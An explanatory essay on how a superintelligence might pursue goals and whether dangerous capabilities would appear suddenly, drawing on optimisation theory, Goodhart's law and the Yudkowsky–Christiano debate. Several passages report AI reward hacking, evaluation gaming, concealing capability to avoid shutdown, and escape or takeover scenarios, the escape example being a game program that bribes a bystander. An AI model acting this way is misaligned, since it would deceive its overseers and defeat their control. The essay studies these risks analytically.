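# How a superintelligent system would achieve its goals, and how dangerous capabilities would first appear

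## The question, and why it is really two questions

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about how it would go about achieving a goal and what people would see beforehand as AI systems became dangerous. Some expect it to use methods no human would foresee. The usual example is new kinds of molecular machinery. Others expect it to do familiar things better, faster and in enormous numbers, and they expect each AI system to be a modest improvement on the one before.

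Air conditioning is a simple example of a method that nobody in the 10th century could have foreseen. Asked to cool a house, an engineer of that time might suggest building somewhere cooler or running water from a stream through the living room, while a 20th-century engineer would install an air conditioner. The earlier engineer may be just as clever, but air conditioners depend on a relation between pressure and temperature, and on the fact that electricity can drive a compressor, and nobody knew either fact then. Even with the exact blueprint, the earlier engineer would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

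The air conditioner is an example of exotic means, which are ways of reaching a goal that rely on facts or techniques the onlookers do not know, or would not recognise as workable if shown the plan. Ordinary means use known techniques, though perhaps combined, repeated or speeded up beyond human capacity. A 10th-century ruler who could run a water channel to every house in a city within a week would be using ordinary means, because the neighbours could follow every step even if the result astonished them.

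Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, used a version of this example in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) to explain what he calls strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if we would not recognise its best strategies as effective even if we were told them in advance. He also pointed out that a system can surprise people without being smarter than they are, by searching where humans have trouble looking. So the test for exotic means should be whether an expert who saw the plan beforehand would agree that it could work, not whether the plan surprises people.

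Authors differ on how clever a system must be to count as a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a very high bar. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. The report says that even such a system would not be omnipotent, and it does not assume that the system could rearrange matter with nanobots.

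### Search, and what it leaves open

Both pictures of superintelligence rest on search. An optimisation process is anything that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score better on some measure. Evolution, the training of a neural network and a person planning a journey are all examples. The search space is the set of all possibilities the process could in principle reach. Evolution works by local search, changing a current solution slightly and keeping each change that helps. A planner can instead search using an internal model of the world (model-based planning), without having to go through bad intermediate steps in reality.

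*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a narrower definition, reserving the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally against an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well but does no searching, so under this definition the optimizer was the person who designed the cap.

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much a search has achieved. If p is the fraction of all possible states of the world that are at least as good as the one the search reached, then the search's power is log₂(1/p) bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target therefore takes about 20 bits. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any arrangement of that many atoms is a car, so designing the Corolla took a great many bits, even though better cars are possible.

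This formula does not include the route to the outcome. Someone who plays against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its moves. Yudkowsky made the same point about lighting a home. People who drill miles underground for geothermal power want light, as the candle-maker did, but they get it through physics the candle-maker never suspected. So someone can consistently be sure that a superintelligence would get what it aims at while having no view on whether its means would be exotic.

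### Two things people call a shortcut

People who build optimisation processes rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, so they supply a proxy, a measurable score for the process to optimise in place of the real goal. If the goal is a cool house, the proxy might be a thermometer reading. A system could lower the reading by inventing the air conditioner, an unfamiliar route to the intended goal. It could also pack the thermometer in ice, which would leave the house hot. Both are shortcuts, but only the second is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

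Stories about AI systems doing surprising things can contain either kind, and the two support different conclusions. A reward hack, such as cooling the thermometer with ice, shows that the designer of the score overlooked an option that a fairly weak system can find. It does not show that the system knows any physics we lack. The remedy also differs, since a second thermometer would expose the ice but would only confirm that the air conditioner works. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for customers setting up an automated search for better programs, warns that a language model's raw gradings make a bad live score, partly because they are "quick to reward-hack". It notes that many users run a similar check, letting a cheap measure drive the search and an expensive one confirm the winners.

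A reward hack could also use exotic means, of course. In that case the second thermometer might be wrong too.

### Means and arrival

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused or misdirected it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (knowing, for instance, whether a test is under way) and self-proliferation (escaping, acquiring resources and running more copies). *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a definition that includes all of these except long-horizon planning. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to put a capability to harmful use. A model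 with a dangerous capability but no such tendency is still a hazard, because a malicious user can direct it to cause harm.

Experts disagree about whether the danger is already here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, some respondents described these risks as low-probability but high-impact, while others said that severe harm has already happened.

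A capability arrives suddenly if it appears far ahead of the trend set by earlier systems. It arrives gradually if earlier systems had it in weaker form, on a trend that someone could have extrapolated. A gradual arrival can still be fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the product of gains in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. A capability that followed this trend would improve very quickly and still count as gradual. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

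Whether a superintelligent system would use exotic means and whether dangerous capabilities would appear suddenly are separate questions, but people often conflate them. This is probably in part because the same people argue about both. Yudkowsky expects exotic means and sharp jumps, while Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident about both. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representatives of camps at opposite ends of an axis that has no agreed name, perhaps because it is more than one axis. Christiano's list of disputes, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), includes sharp capability gains as one numbered item and the claim that AI systems will understand many things humans don't as another. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on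 AI alignment, likewise lists unforeseeable strategies and rapid capability gain as separate properties.

Taken together, the questions allow four combinations.

| | Sudden arrival | Gradual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Exotic means** | A system with no notable engineering record builds molecular nanotechnology that nobody foresaw | A system builds nanotechnology after earlier systems performed a visible series of weaker feats |
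| **Ordinary means** | A new model jumps from finding occasional software flaws to running familiar kinds of cyber attack better than any human team | Firms and governments that compete with one another hand more and more decisions to AI, until humans have little influence left |

Christiano argues that before any AI system can develop nanotechnology, others will have done something slightly less impressive. If nanotechnology comes at all, he would expect it to follow a series of weaker feats. Others expect humans to lose influence slowly. One expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, describes AI systems that grow the food, run the factories and advise the governments. The expert writes that these systems might overthrow humans in a sudden revolution, or that humans might "lose control over the world without noticing it" and dwindle in number over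 a generation.

An event can be sudden even if the capabilities behind it developed gradually. Christiano sees a good chance that AI systems would disempower humanity in an abrupt "coup", even though he expects the abilities behind it to have grown visibly beforehand. Military coups are similar, since the army already has the weapons it uses.

The two questions affect each other in one way. If a capability grows through visible stages, people can learn the facts behind it, and methods that would once have seemed exotic become ordinary. People in the 10th century could not have understood air conditioning, but it was unremarkable by the 20th because people had learned the steps in between. But this depends on each stage lasting long enough for humans to study it, and the stages may be too short if AI systems are doing the research.

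### What depends on the answer

The most obvious difference between a slow and a fast takeoff is how much warning people get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that in a slow takeoff the AI revolution becomes obvious before it becomes catastrophic, so researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments have time to act. In a fast takeoff, researchers must work out the theory of how to control a superintelligent system in advance, without weaker systems to test first.

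The essay reports Yudkowsky's reply that progress can be smooth on the right graph and still surprise everyone. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, and people can measure it only vaguely. The year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A system might also conceal its ability if it predicted that humans would otherwise switch it off. Some current evidence supports a related worry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Gradual progress can therefore give warning, but only if someone measures the right quantity and the system isn't hiding it.

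The means matter more in deciding what testers should look for. The thresholds developers publish mostly concern ordinary means. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its cyber threshold at a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Its weapons threshold is a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testers know what success looks like in both cases. They could not write a test for a technique nobody has thought of, and if a model proposed such a technique, they might well mark it wrong.

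Testers can check for the skills a system would need to develop exotic technology. Arbital describes one route to molecular nanotechnology, in which a system learns to predict protein structures, then designs proteins to order, and then has enough engineering ability to build on them. Genewein and colleagues consider AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, already superhuman in that single domain. So even exotic means might have precursors that testers could recognise, provided the route to them involves problems humans have already posed.

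Both questions also affect how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate smaller or earlier models before a large training run and try to forecast the results from them. This is sensible if capabilities arrive gradually and much less useful if they don't. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky blurs two claims. He accepts that humanity must get alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers intend) right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that experiments and failures before that try can teach us nothing about alignment, partly because developers train continuously as intelligence rises and so never need one big transfer from weak systems to strong ones. A sudden jump in capabilities would undermine that argument. Exotic means would weaken it even without a jump, because years of blocking known attacks give little assurance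 against one that nobody has discovered.

### What can count as evidence

Evidence could in principle settle much of this dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast and identify root disagreements, the points where opposing arguments diverge. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and 11% concerned values. One root disagreement between the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked.

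No superintelligence exists to examine, so all the evidence is indirect. Genewein and colleagues distinguish reasoning from below, which extrapolates from today's systems, from reasoning from above, which starts from the theoretical limits of intelligence. These limits hold however a system becomes capable, but they describe an ideal agent that no computer could run. Evidence from below is more plentiful, and includes experiments in which search processes and trained agents are free to find their own solutions, several years of scores on tests of cyber attack and persuasion, and records of AI agents that misbehaved in real use. AI systems also produced a large body of mathematics in 2026, and mathematicians can read the proofs and judge whether the ideas are new. Engineering analysis adds estimates of how far thinking can replace physical experiment.

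A proof can show something about how a superintelligent system would achieve its goals. A series of test scores shows almost nothing about that, but it is evidence about how dangerous capabilities first appear. A large jump in scores would immediately count against people who expect gradual progress, whereas anyone who expects a jump can answer a smooth record by saying that it hasn't happened yet.

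## What the theory of optimisation says about small steps and large jumps

Suppose an engineer lines up ten designs for a water pump so that each differs from its neighbours by one part. In order, they deliver 3, 5, 7, 6, 4, 2, 5, 9, 12 and 10 litres a minute. A local search moves to a neighbouring design only if that design delivers more. If it starts at the first design, it stops at the third, because the designs on either side deliver only 5 and 6. To reach the ninth design, which delivers 12, it would have to accept three losses in a row.

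Researchers call such an arrangement a landscape. The third design is a low peak, the ninth is a high one, and the sixth is the bottom of the valley between them. Half of the ten starting points lead to the low peak. With only two peaks, the engineer can find the high one by restarting from a random design a few times, but this becomes much less reliable as the number of peaks grows.

*Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) gives an example from the NK model, a standard way to generate artificial landscapes. A design is a row of N on-off switches, and each switch's contribution depends on its own setting and those of K others. One landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 had 65,536 designs and 296 peaks. The lower peaks were on average 81% as good as the best design, while the average design was 60% as good. A search that starts from an average design and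 stops on a typical lower peak therefore closes about half the gap to the best design.

K controls how rugged the landscape is. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) compares the two extremes. When K is zero, a climb takes about N/2 steps, or about 500 for 1,000 switches, and reaches the top. When every switch affects every other, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N, so a climb with 1,000 switches takes roughly ten steps and probably ends on a local peak.

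Evolution stops on local peaks for the same reason. Orr (2002), in *The population genetics of adaptation*, considers a DNA sequence that is fitter than everything one mutation away. He calls a still fitter sequence two mutations away "essentially irrelevant". The intermediate sequence is harmful and stays rare, and the second mutation has to occur in one of its few carriers, so reaching the fitter sequence takes on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At a rate of one in a billion, that is 10¹⁸ generations. He adds that the argument may fail in species with extremely large populations or high mutation rates.

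Researchers have long disagreed about how often real searches get stuck. The geneticist Sewall Wright thought in 1932 that fitness landscapes were full of local peaks. His fellow geneticist Ronald Fisher replied that a peak in many dimensions must be better than its neighbours in every direction at once, so most points should have some way up. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, show that both can be right. If every sequence of length *L* gets a random fitness and each site can take *a* values, a given sequence is a peak with probability 1/((*a* − 1)*L* + 1). For 100 letters of DNA, that is 1 in 301. But there are 4¹⁰⁰ such sequences, so the expected number of peaks is about 5 × 10⁵⁷.

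Measurements of real landscapes haven't settled the matter either. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of an Omicron variant. The mutations can be added one at a time in about 1.3 trillion orders, and none of these orders improves the protein's binding to human cells at every step. The researchers concluded that binding was the wrong measure of fitness, since Omicron probably spread by evading immunity. Another study covered nine positions in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* and found a very rugged landscape on which evolution could still reach high peaks easily.

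A search can also fail by being too slow. *The computational complexity of progress*, a forum post on work by Artem Kaznatcheev, points out that two landscapes, each with a single peak and no valleys, can take enormously different times to climb as the number of dimensions increases. *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (2026) reports a milder case. In simulations where a network evolved to compute a simple logical function, the number of mutations grew roughly in proportion to the network's size, but it hardly grew with a different starting network.

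### Planning across the valley

Model-based planning crosses the valley in simulation. If the engineer has a simulator that predicts the flow from all ten pumps, she can compare them and build the ninth without building the fourth to the eighth. Simulating the bad designs takes only some computing time.

She may not be able to build it from scratch, though. Suppose the pump supplies a town and she can change only one part a month while it runs. The flow goes from 7 litres to 6, then 4, then 2, then 5, and doesn't rise above 7 until the fifth month. By the end of the seventh month, the town has received slightly more water than the old pump would have supplied. Local search could never take this route, because each of the first three changes reduces the flow. During those three months, anyone who looked only at the flow would conclude that the engineer was ruining the pump. So a plan can be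 a large jump in design and still be carried out through six small changes.

Her simulator will also be wrong sometimes. If each step of a 30-step plan works as predicted with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, the whole plan works as predicted with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. She can find an error before she has wasted much work if she tests as she goes. So a planner may prefer small real steps even where a single leap is physically possible.

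Some evidence suggests that thinking in stages also helps. *Dealing with complexity* (2015) simulated problem solvers who either considered a whole system from the start or gradually widened the part they searched. Widening the search in small steps could give a distinctly better final design, though this advantage could disappear under time pressure. Large additions did no harm if they came early.

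### How large a blind change can be

A search without a model could try to leap the valley at random. In 1930 Fisher worked out how the size of a random change affects its chance of helping. He treated an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait, and assumed a single best combination of traits at some distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum. In the form that Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give for large n, the probability of this is

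P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

The formula follows from the law of cosines. If the mutation makes an angle θ with the line to the optimum, the new squared distance is z² + r² − 2zr cos θ, which is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/(2z). When the number of dimensions n is large, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line to the optimum, and cos θ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

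With n = 100 traits and z = 1, a small change of r = 0.02 gives r√n/2z = 0.1 and P = 0.46, so it helps almost half the time. A large change of r = 0.5 gives r√n/2z = 2.5 and P = 0.006, so it helps about once in 160 attempts. With 10,000 traits, even the small change helps only 16% of the time.

The penalty on large changes comes from not knowing the direction. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) notes that a mutation of size r pointing straight at an optimum a distance z away helps whenever r is less than 2z, beyond which it overshoots and lands further away. The number of traits doesn't matter in this case. Knowing the direction roughly also helps a lot. A planner whose direction is 60 degrees off has cos θ = 0.5, so any change smaller than z helps, however many traits there are. This is probably the main reason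 not to apply Fisher's conclusion directly to a superintelligence, which would presumably have some idea which way to go.

Evolution takes larger steps than Fisher thought. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that most new mutations, including helpful ones, vanish by chance while few individuals carry them. A mutation with a reproductive advantage s survives with probability about 2s, so one with an advantage of 0.1% survives about once in 500 appearances, and one with an advantage of 5% about once in ten. If the advantage is proportional to r, evolution keeps changes of size r at a rate proportional to r × P. In the example with 100 traits, that product is 0.009 for the small change and 0.003 for the large one. It is 0.034 for an intermediate change of r = 0.15, so evolution keeps changes of this size at the highest rate of the three.

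Kimura considered one step at a time. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, looked at all the steps to the optimum and found that their sizes follow a nearly exponential distribution, with a few large steps and many small ones. The result held in simulations as long as small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance. The large steps tend to come first. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes this as partly vindicating both Kimura and Fisher, because steps far from the optimum are much larger than Fisher thought, but close to it overshooting becomes the main problem, as he worried it would.

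Field data fit this theory reasonably well. Orr cites a study in which as few as five regions of the genome accounted for the great differences between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* reports that the measured effects of over 3,000 regions in plants and stickleback fish closely match Orr's predicted distribution. The large steps were large only by the standards of mutations, and none produced a new organ all at once.

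Something similar applies to firms looking for better technology. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, modelled a firm that pays for each search. If its present technology is poor or average, it does best to search among very different technologies, and as it improves it should search among more similar ones. Large jumps make sense from a poor starting position because most alternatives are no worse.

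Fisher's √n may also exaggerate how badly blind search copes with many dimensions. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) analyses a simple scheme that tries M small random changes to a set of numbers and keeps the best one if it is an improvement. On average, this moves in the direction of steepest improvement without calculating that direction. It is slower than a method that calculates it, but the slowdown depends on the number of directions with substantial curvature (the effective rank), not on the total number of dimensions. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions, which may explain how researchers have trained networks with up to a billion parameters in this way. Whitelam calls the slowdown result a scaling argument, because it assumes a fixed bowl-shaped landscape that real networks may not have.

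### What more attempts buy

In Whitelam's scheme, progress per round grows only in proportion to √(ln M) when M, the number of attempts per round, is large. With 1,000 attempts per round, the search moves about eight times as fast as with one, but uses 1,000 times the computation. This is because, in general, the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws increases.

The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, for N between 2 and 100 million (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*). The second column below comes from this formula. The third is for payoffs where the chance of getting at least x is 1/x², measured in multiples of the smallest possible payoff.

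| Draws | Expected best, normal payoffs | Expected best, heavy-tailed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,770 |

If payoffs are normally distributed, the best of ten draws is expected to be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand 3.2, and the best of a million only 4.9. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected best of ten billion at about 6.4. In Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, finding the best of a thousand takes about ten bits and the best of a million about twenty, so the second ten bits add only about half as much as the first. If the quality of ideas were normally distributed, a superintelligence that merely had a thousand times as many ideas as humanity would not have a dramatically better best idea. To do much better, it would have to draw from a better distribution,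 which requires knowing something about where good ideas lie.

Heavy-tailed payoffs, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, reverse this. For the heavy-tailed distribution in the third column, a thousand times as many draws makes the best find about 32 times as good. A draw that beats the record is also, on average, twice as good as that record, whereas a normal draw that beats a record of 3.2 does so by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A long run of modest finds is therefore weak evidence that the next record will be only a modest improvement.

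Orr's 2002 theory of evolution on DNA sequences excludes the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions by assumption. His results on the size of evolutionary steps therefore cannot support the claim that payoffs in another field, such as new technologies, have light tails; someone has to measure those payoffs to find out.

### Selecting hard on a flawed score

So far the search has been able to see the true value of what it finds. In practice it sees a proxy. The simplest model is

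proxy = true value + error,

with the two parts independent of each other. Suppose both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Then half of any selected score is real, because value and error are equally likely sources of a high score. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. Choosing by true value directly would have given 4.9. The winner is a disappointment compared with its score, but harder selection still produces better results. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, only a tenth of the score is real, and the best of a million has a true value of about 1.5.

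The candidate with the highest score is rarely the one with the highest true value. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that, if score and true value are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same candidate ranks first on both shrinks towards 1/N as the number of candidates, N, grows. The top scorer's true value is normally still well above average.

If the true value is still normally distributed but the error has a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error of at least x is 1/x², moderate selection helps but harder selection loses most of the benefit. Candidates that score above 3 have an average true value of 0.84 standard deviations. The average falls to 0.47 for candidates above 5, 0.21 above 10, and 0.02 above 100. A true value large enough to produce a score of 100 is so improbable that practically every candidate with such a score got there through error,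 and its true value is on average about the same as an ordinary candidate's.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both cases. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the expected true value falls back to what it would be without any selection as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. The first result is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because people end up no worse off on average than if they had chosen at random, apart from the wasted effort.

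The same problem can defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, using a measure called KL divergence. Suppose some outputs mistakenly receive an absurdly high score, t. A model that produces such outputs with probability c/t adds about c to its average score. As t grows, the model needs to produce them less often, and if the score is heavy-tailed, the penalty shrinks towards zero. Unless the score is bounded, the model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score while behaving almost exactly as before.

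Kwa and colleagues tested two scoring models of the kind developers use in such training and found that the scores looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, though they warn that future scoring models may differ. They also think value and error are probably not independent in practice, which seems the more serious gap in the theoretical model.

The thermometer packed in ice shows why. Among ordinary houses, a lower reading nearly always means a cooler house, but most of the lowest readings anyone could produce would come from ice. This failure, known as extremal Goodhart, differs from random noise because the relation between the reading and the house's temperature holds in normal use and breaks down outside it. Kwa and colleagues cite related work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which resources are limited and raising the score uses up resources the true goal needs. In cases like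 these, hard selection can leave people worse off than no selection at all. A more powerful search reaches further outside the normal range, so it makes this failure more likely unless the scoring method improves too.

Selecting on a proxy therefore favours strange solutions, even when the designer wanted ordinary ones. Some of these solutions achieve the real goal, as an air conditioner cools a room, and others only improve the measurement, as ice on the thermometer does. The theory gives no general ratio between the two, because it depends on whether the true value or the proxy's error has the heavier tail.

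### What the no-free-lunch theorems leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. People sometimes cite them as proof that no search method, and so no intelligence, can be better than another in general, but the theorems concern only that average. Suppose there are three boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever someone finds in the first two boxes, the third is as likely to hold a 1 as a 0, so no rule for choosing which box to open next can do better on average than any other. The same holds for larger problems. Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that if every problem is equally likely, a method that moves towards better scores does no better on average than one that moves towards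 worse scores.

Some problems arise more often than others, and Wolpert says explicitly that the theorems do not recommend assuming otherwise. His more basic result is that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods perform equally well across a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidate solutions of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. Practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, two pumps that differ by one part usually deliver similar amounts of water, and shuffling would destroy that regularity.

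The no-free-lunch theorems neither rule out nor support the possibility of a system that is far better than humans at nearly every problem people care about. Wolpert stresses that the non-uniform distribution of real problems is not by itself a reason to prefer any particular method. Anyone who thinks that one kind of search will do well across engineering, persuasion and biology has to explain what regularities those fields share and how the search would exploit them. The theorems also count only the number of candidates a method tries, and testing candidates blindly is a poor description of how an engineer who can read the equations for a pump would work.

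### Which problems reward jumps

Ruggedness alone does not favour large jumps. Valleys stop a local search, but a random jump on a very rugged landscape amounts to picking a point at random, which gives the poor results in the second column of the table. Jumps are worthwhile when the searcher has a model good enough to tell which distant peak is worth reaching, or when the value of outcomes is so heavy-tailed that a rare find outweighs many failures. On a smooth landscape, small steps reach the top anyway, and a model mainly saves time.

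Either small steps or large jumps can be better, depending on what a trial costs and what a failure damages. Suppose a small step has a 50% chance of gaining $1, and a large one has a 1% chance of gaining $100. If trials are free, the large step is worth twice as much on average. If every trial costs $0.60, the small step loses money on average and the large one still makes it, so a fixed cost favours large steps. But if a failed large step wrecks the equipment or kills the organism, small steps are much better. A good model is also more valuable when trials are expensive, because each trial in the model replaces a real one. When the model is doubtful, even a very intelligent planner has a reason to proceed in stages and measure the results.

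This does not settle whether dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, because the size of a step in the search does not determine the size of its effect. Developers train neural networks by making many small changes to billions of numbers, which is local search. If the resulting network can plan, it can cross valleys (the worse designs that lie between a good design and a better one) that its training could not. Humans can do this too, although evolution produced them in small steps. The jump would then occur in what the network designs, even though every change during its training was small.

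## The argument that a superintelligence would use means we cannot foresee

A trained network may be able to design things quite unlike anything its training passed through, and people would naturally like to know beforehand what those things will be. Yudkowsky argues that, with a superintelligence, they mostly can't know. His argument has four premises:

1. The real world is a rich domain, and humans do not know all its rules.
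2. A better searcher considers options that humans did not think of.
3. Some of those options depend on facts humans lack, so humans would not recognise them as workable even if someone described them.
4. A capable agent picks whatever serves its goal best, so its plan does at least as well as the best plan humans can think of.

He concludes that people can be confident a superintelligence would get what it aims at without being able to say how.

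Arbital calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, since anyone can work through the whole game. A problem with one good answer among countless equally bad ones isn't rich either, because nothing guides the search. A superintelligence might do no better on it than a person.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its options in their minds. This requires only a rich domain and an agent that searches it well enough. An agent is strongly uncontainable when people would not recognise its best strategy even if they were told it, which also requires facts they don't know.

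Even a simple game limits an agent only if the agent can affect nothing outside the game. Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, a program that plays perfectly can only draw against someone who knows how to avoid losing. But Yudkowsky imagines the program using the transistors of the computer it runs on as a radio, getting onto the internet and offering a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

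### Whether there are rules we do not know

One reason to expect strong uncontainability is that some domains are complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and afterimages. He argues that if people understand their own minds this poorly, they should expect a superintelligence to beat them by methods that look like magic even to someone watching.

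History gives another reason to expect methods we cannot foresee. People in the 20th century had the same kind of brain as people in the 10th, yet they could cool a house in a way their ancestors would not have recognised. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of the universe. But the 20th century's advantage came from roughly a thousand years of observation and experiment. The example is therefore good evidence that a large gap in knowledge makes methods unrecognisable, but much weaker evidence that intelligence alone can create such a gap quickly.

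However, people understand some domains well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and understand the molecular dynamics behind them, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. But such knowledge is more useful for ruling out outcomes than for predicting how a possible outcome would be reached. Chemists who know all the relevant laws still can't calculate what many large molecules will do, so a superintelligence could propose a drug that they could check only by making it.

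A further objection comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of aliens even though the universe is so large and old. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. The paradox is therefore some evidence that even the most capable agents cannot travel this way. The evidence is weak, partly because civilisations may be rare. It also concerns only abilities whose effects would be visible across space, which excludes, for example, an undiscovered way of persuading people.

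### What the chess comparison supports

Deep Blue's opponents can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict every move could play just as well by making the same moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

The comparison with chess is sound on this point, and chess ratings let us calculate the odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated his own rating at about 1100 and that of the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3549. The standard formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game, and he could calculate this without knowing how Stockfish would play.

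Chess gives no support to the idea that a superintelligence would use exotic means. Both players know all the rules, and an expert shown the winning line in advance could play it through and confirm that it works. The same is true of Go. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the research institute Yudkowsky founded, points out that Go programs went in a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. But the programs overtook humans entirely within rules that humans had written.

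The prediction that the better player wins also depends on a fair starting position. titotal tested this by removing some of Stockfish's pieces before each game. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to him. Without its two bishops, it lost about half. With only a rook missing, it beat him about 20 times before he drew a game, and he played about 30 more before he won. He suggests that humans might similarly defeat a much cleverer AI system if they discovered it early, while they still controlled the armies and the electricity supply.

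Stockfish may not be a fair test of what intelligence can do from a bad position, because it normally plays with a full set of pieces. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* makes this point by comparing it to a footballer with his legs tied together, who keeps trying to play normally and falls over when he would do better to hop. It suggests that an engine trained to play with missing pieces would beat an amateur easily. As titotal acknowledges, the real world also offers secrets, betrayals and new technology, which favour the cleverer side. But anyone who predicts that superintelligence will win still has to estimate what each side starts with.

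### Never missing an option you can see

The premise that an agent's plan will be at least as good as ours is called instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to a group of people and within a domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by its own preferences, as the best strategy those people can think of. An agent is epistemically efficient if they cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Stock markets come close to epistemic efficiency over short periods. Share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict that a large company's shares will rise 10% next month.

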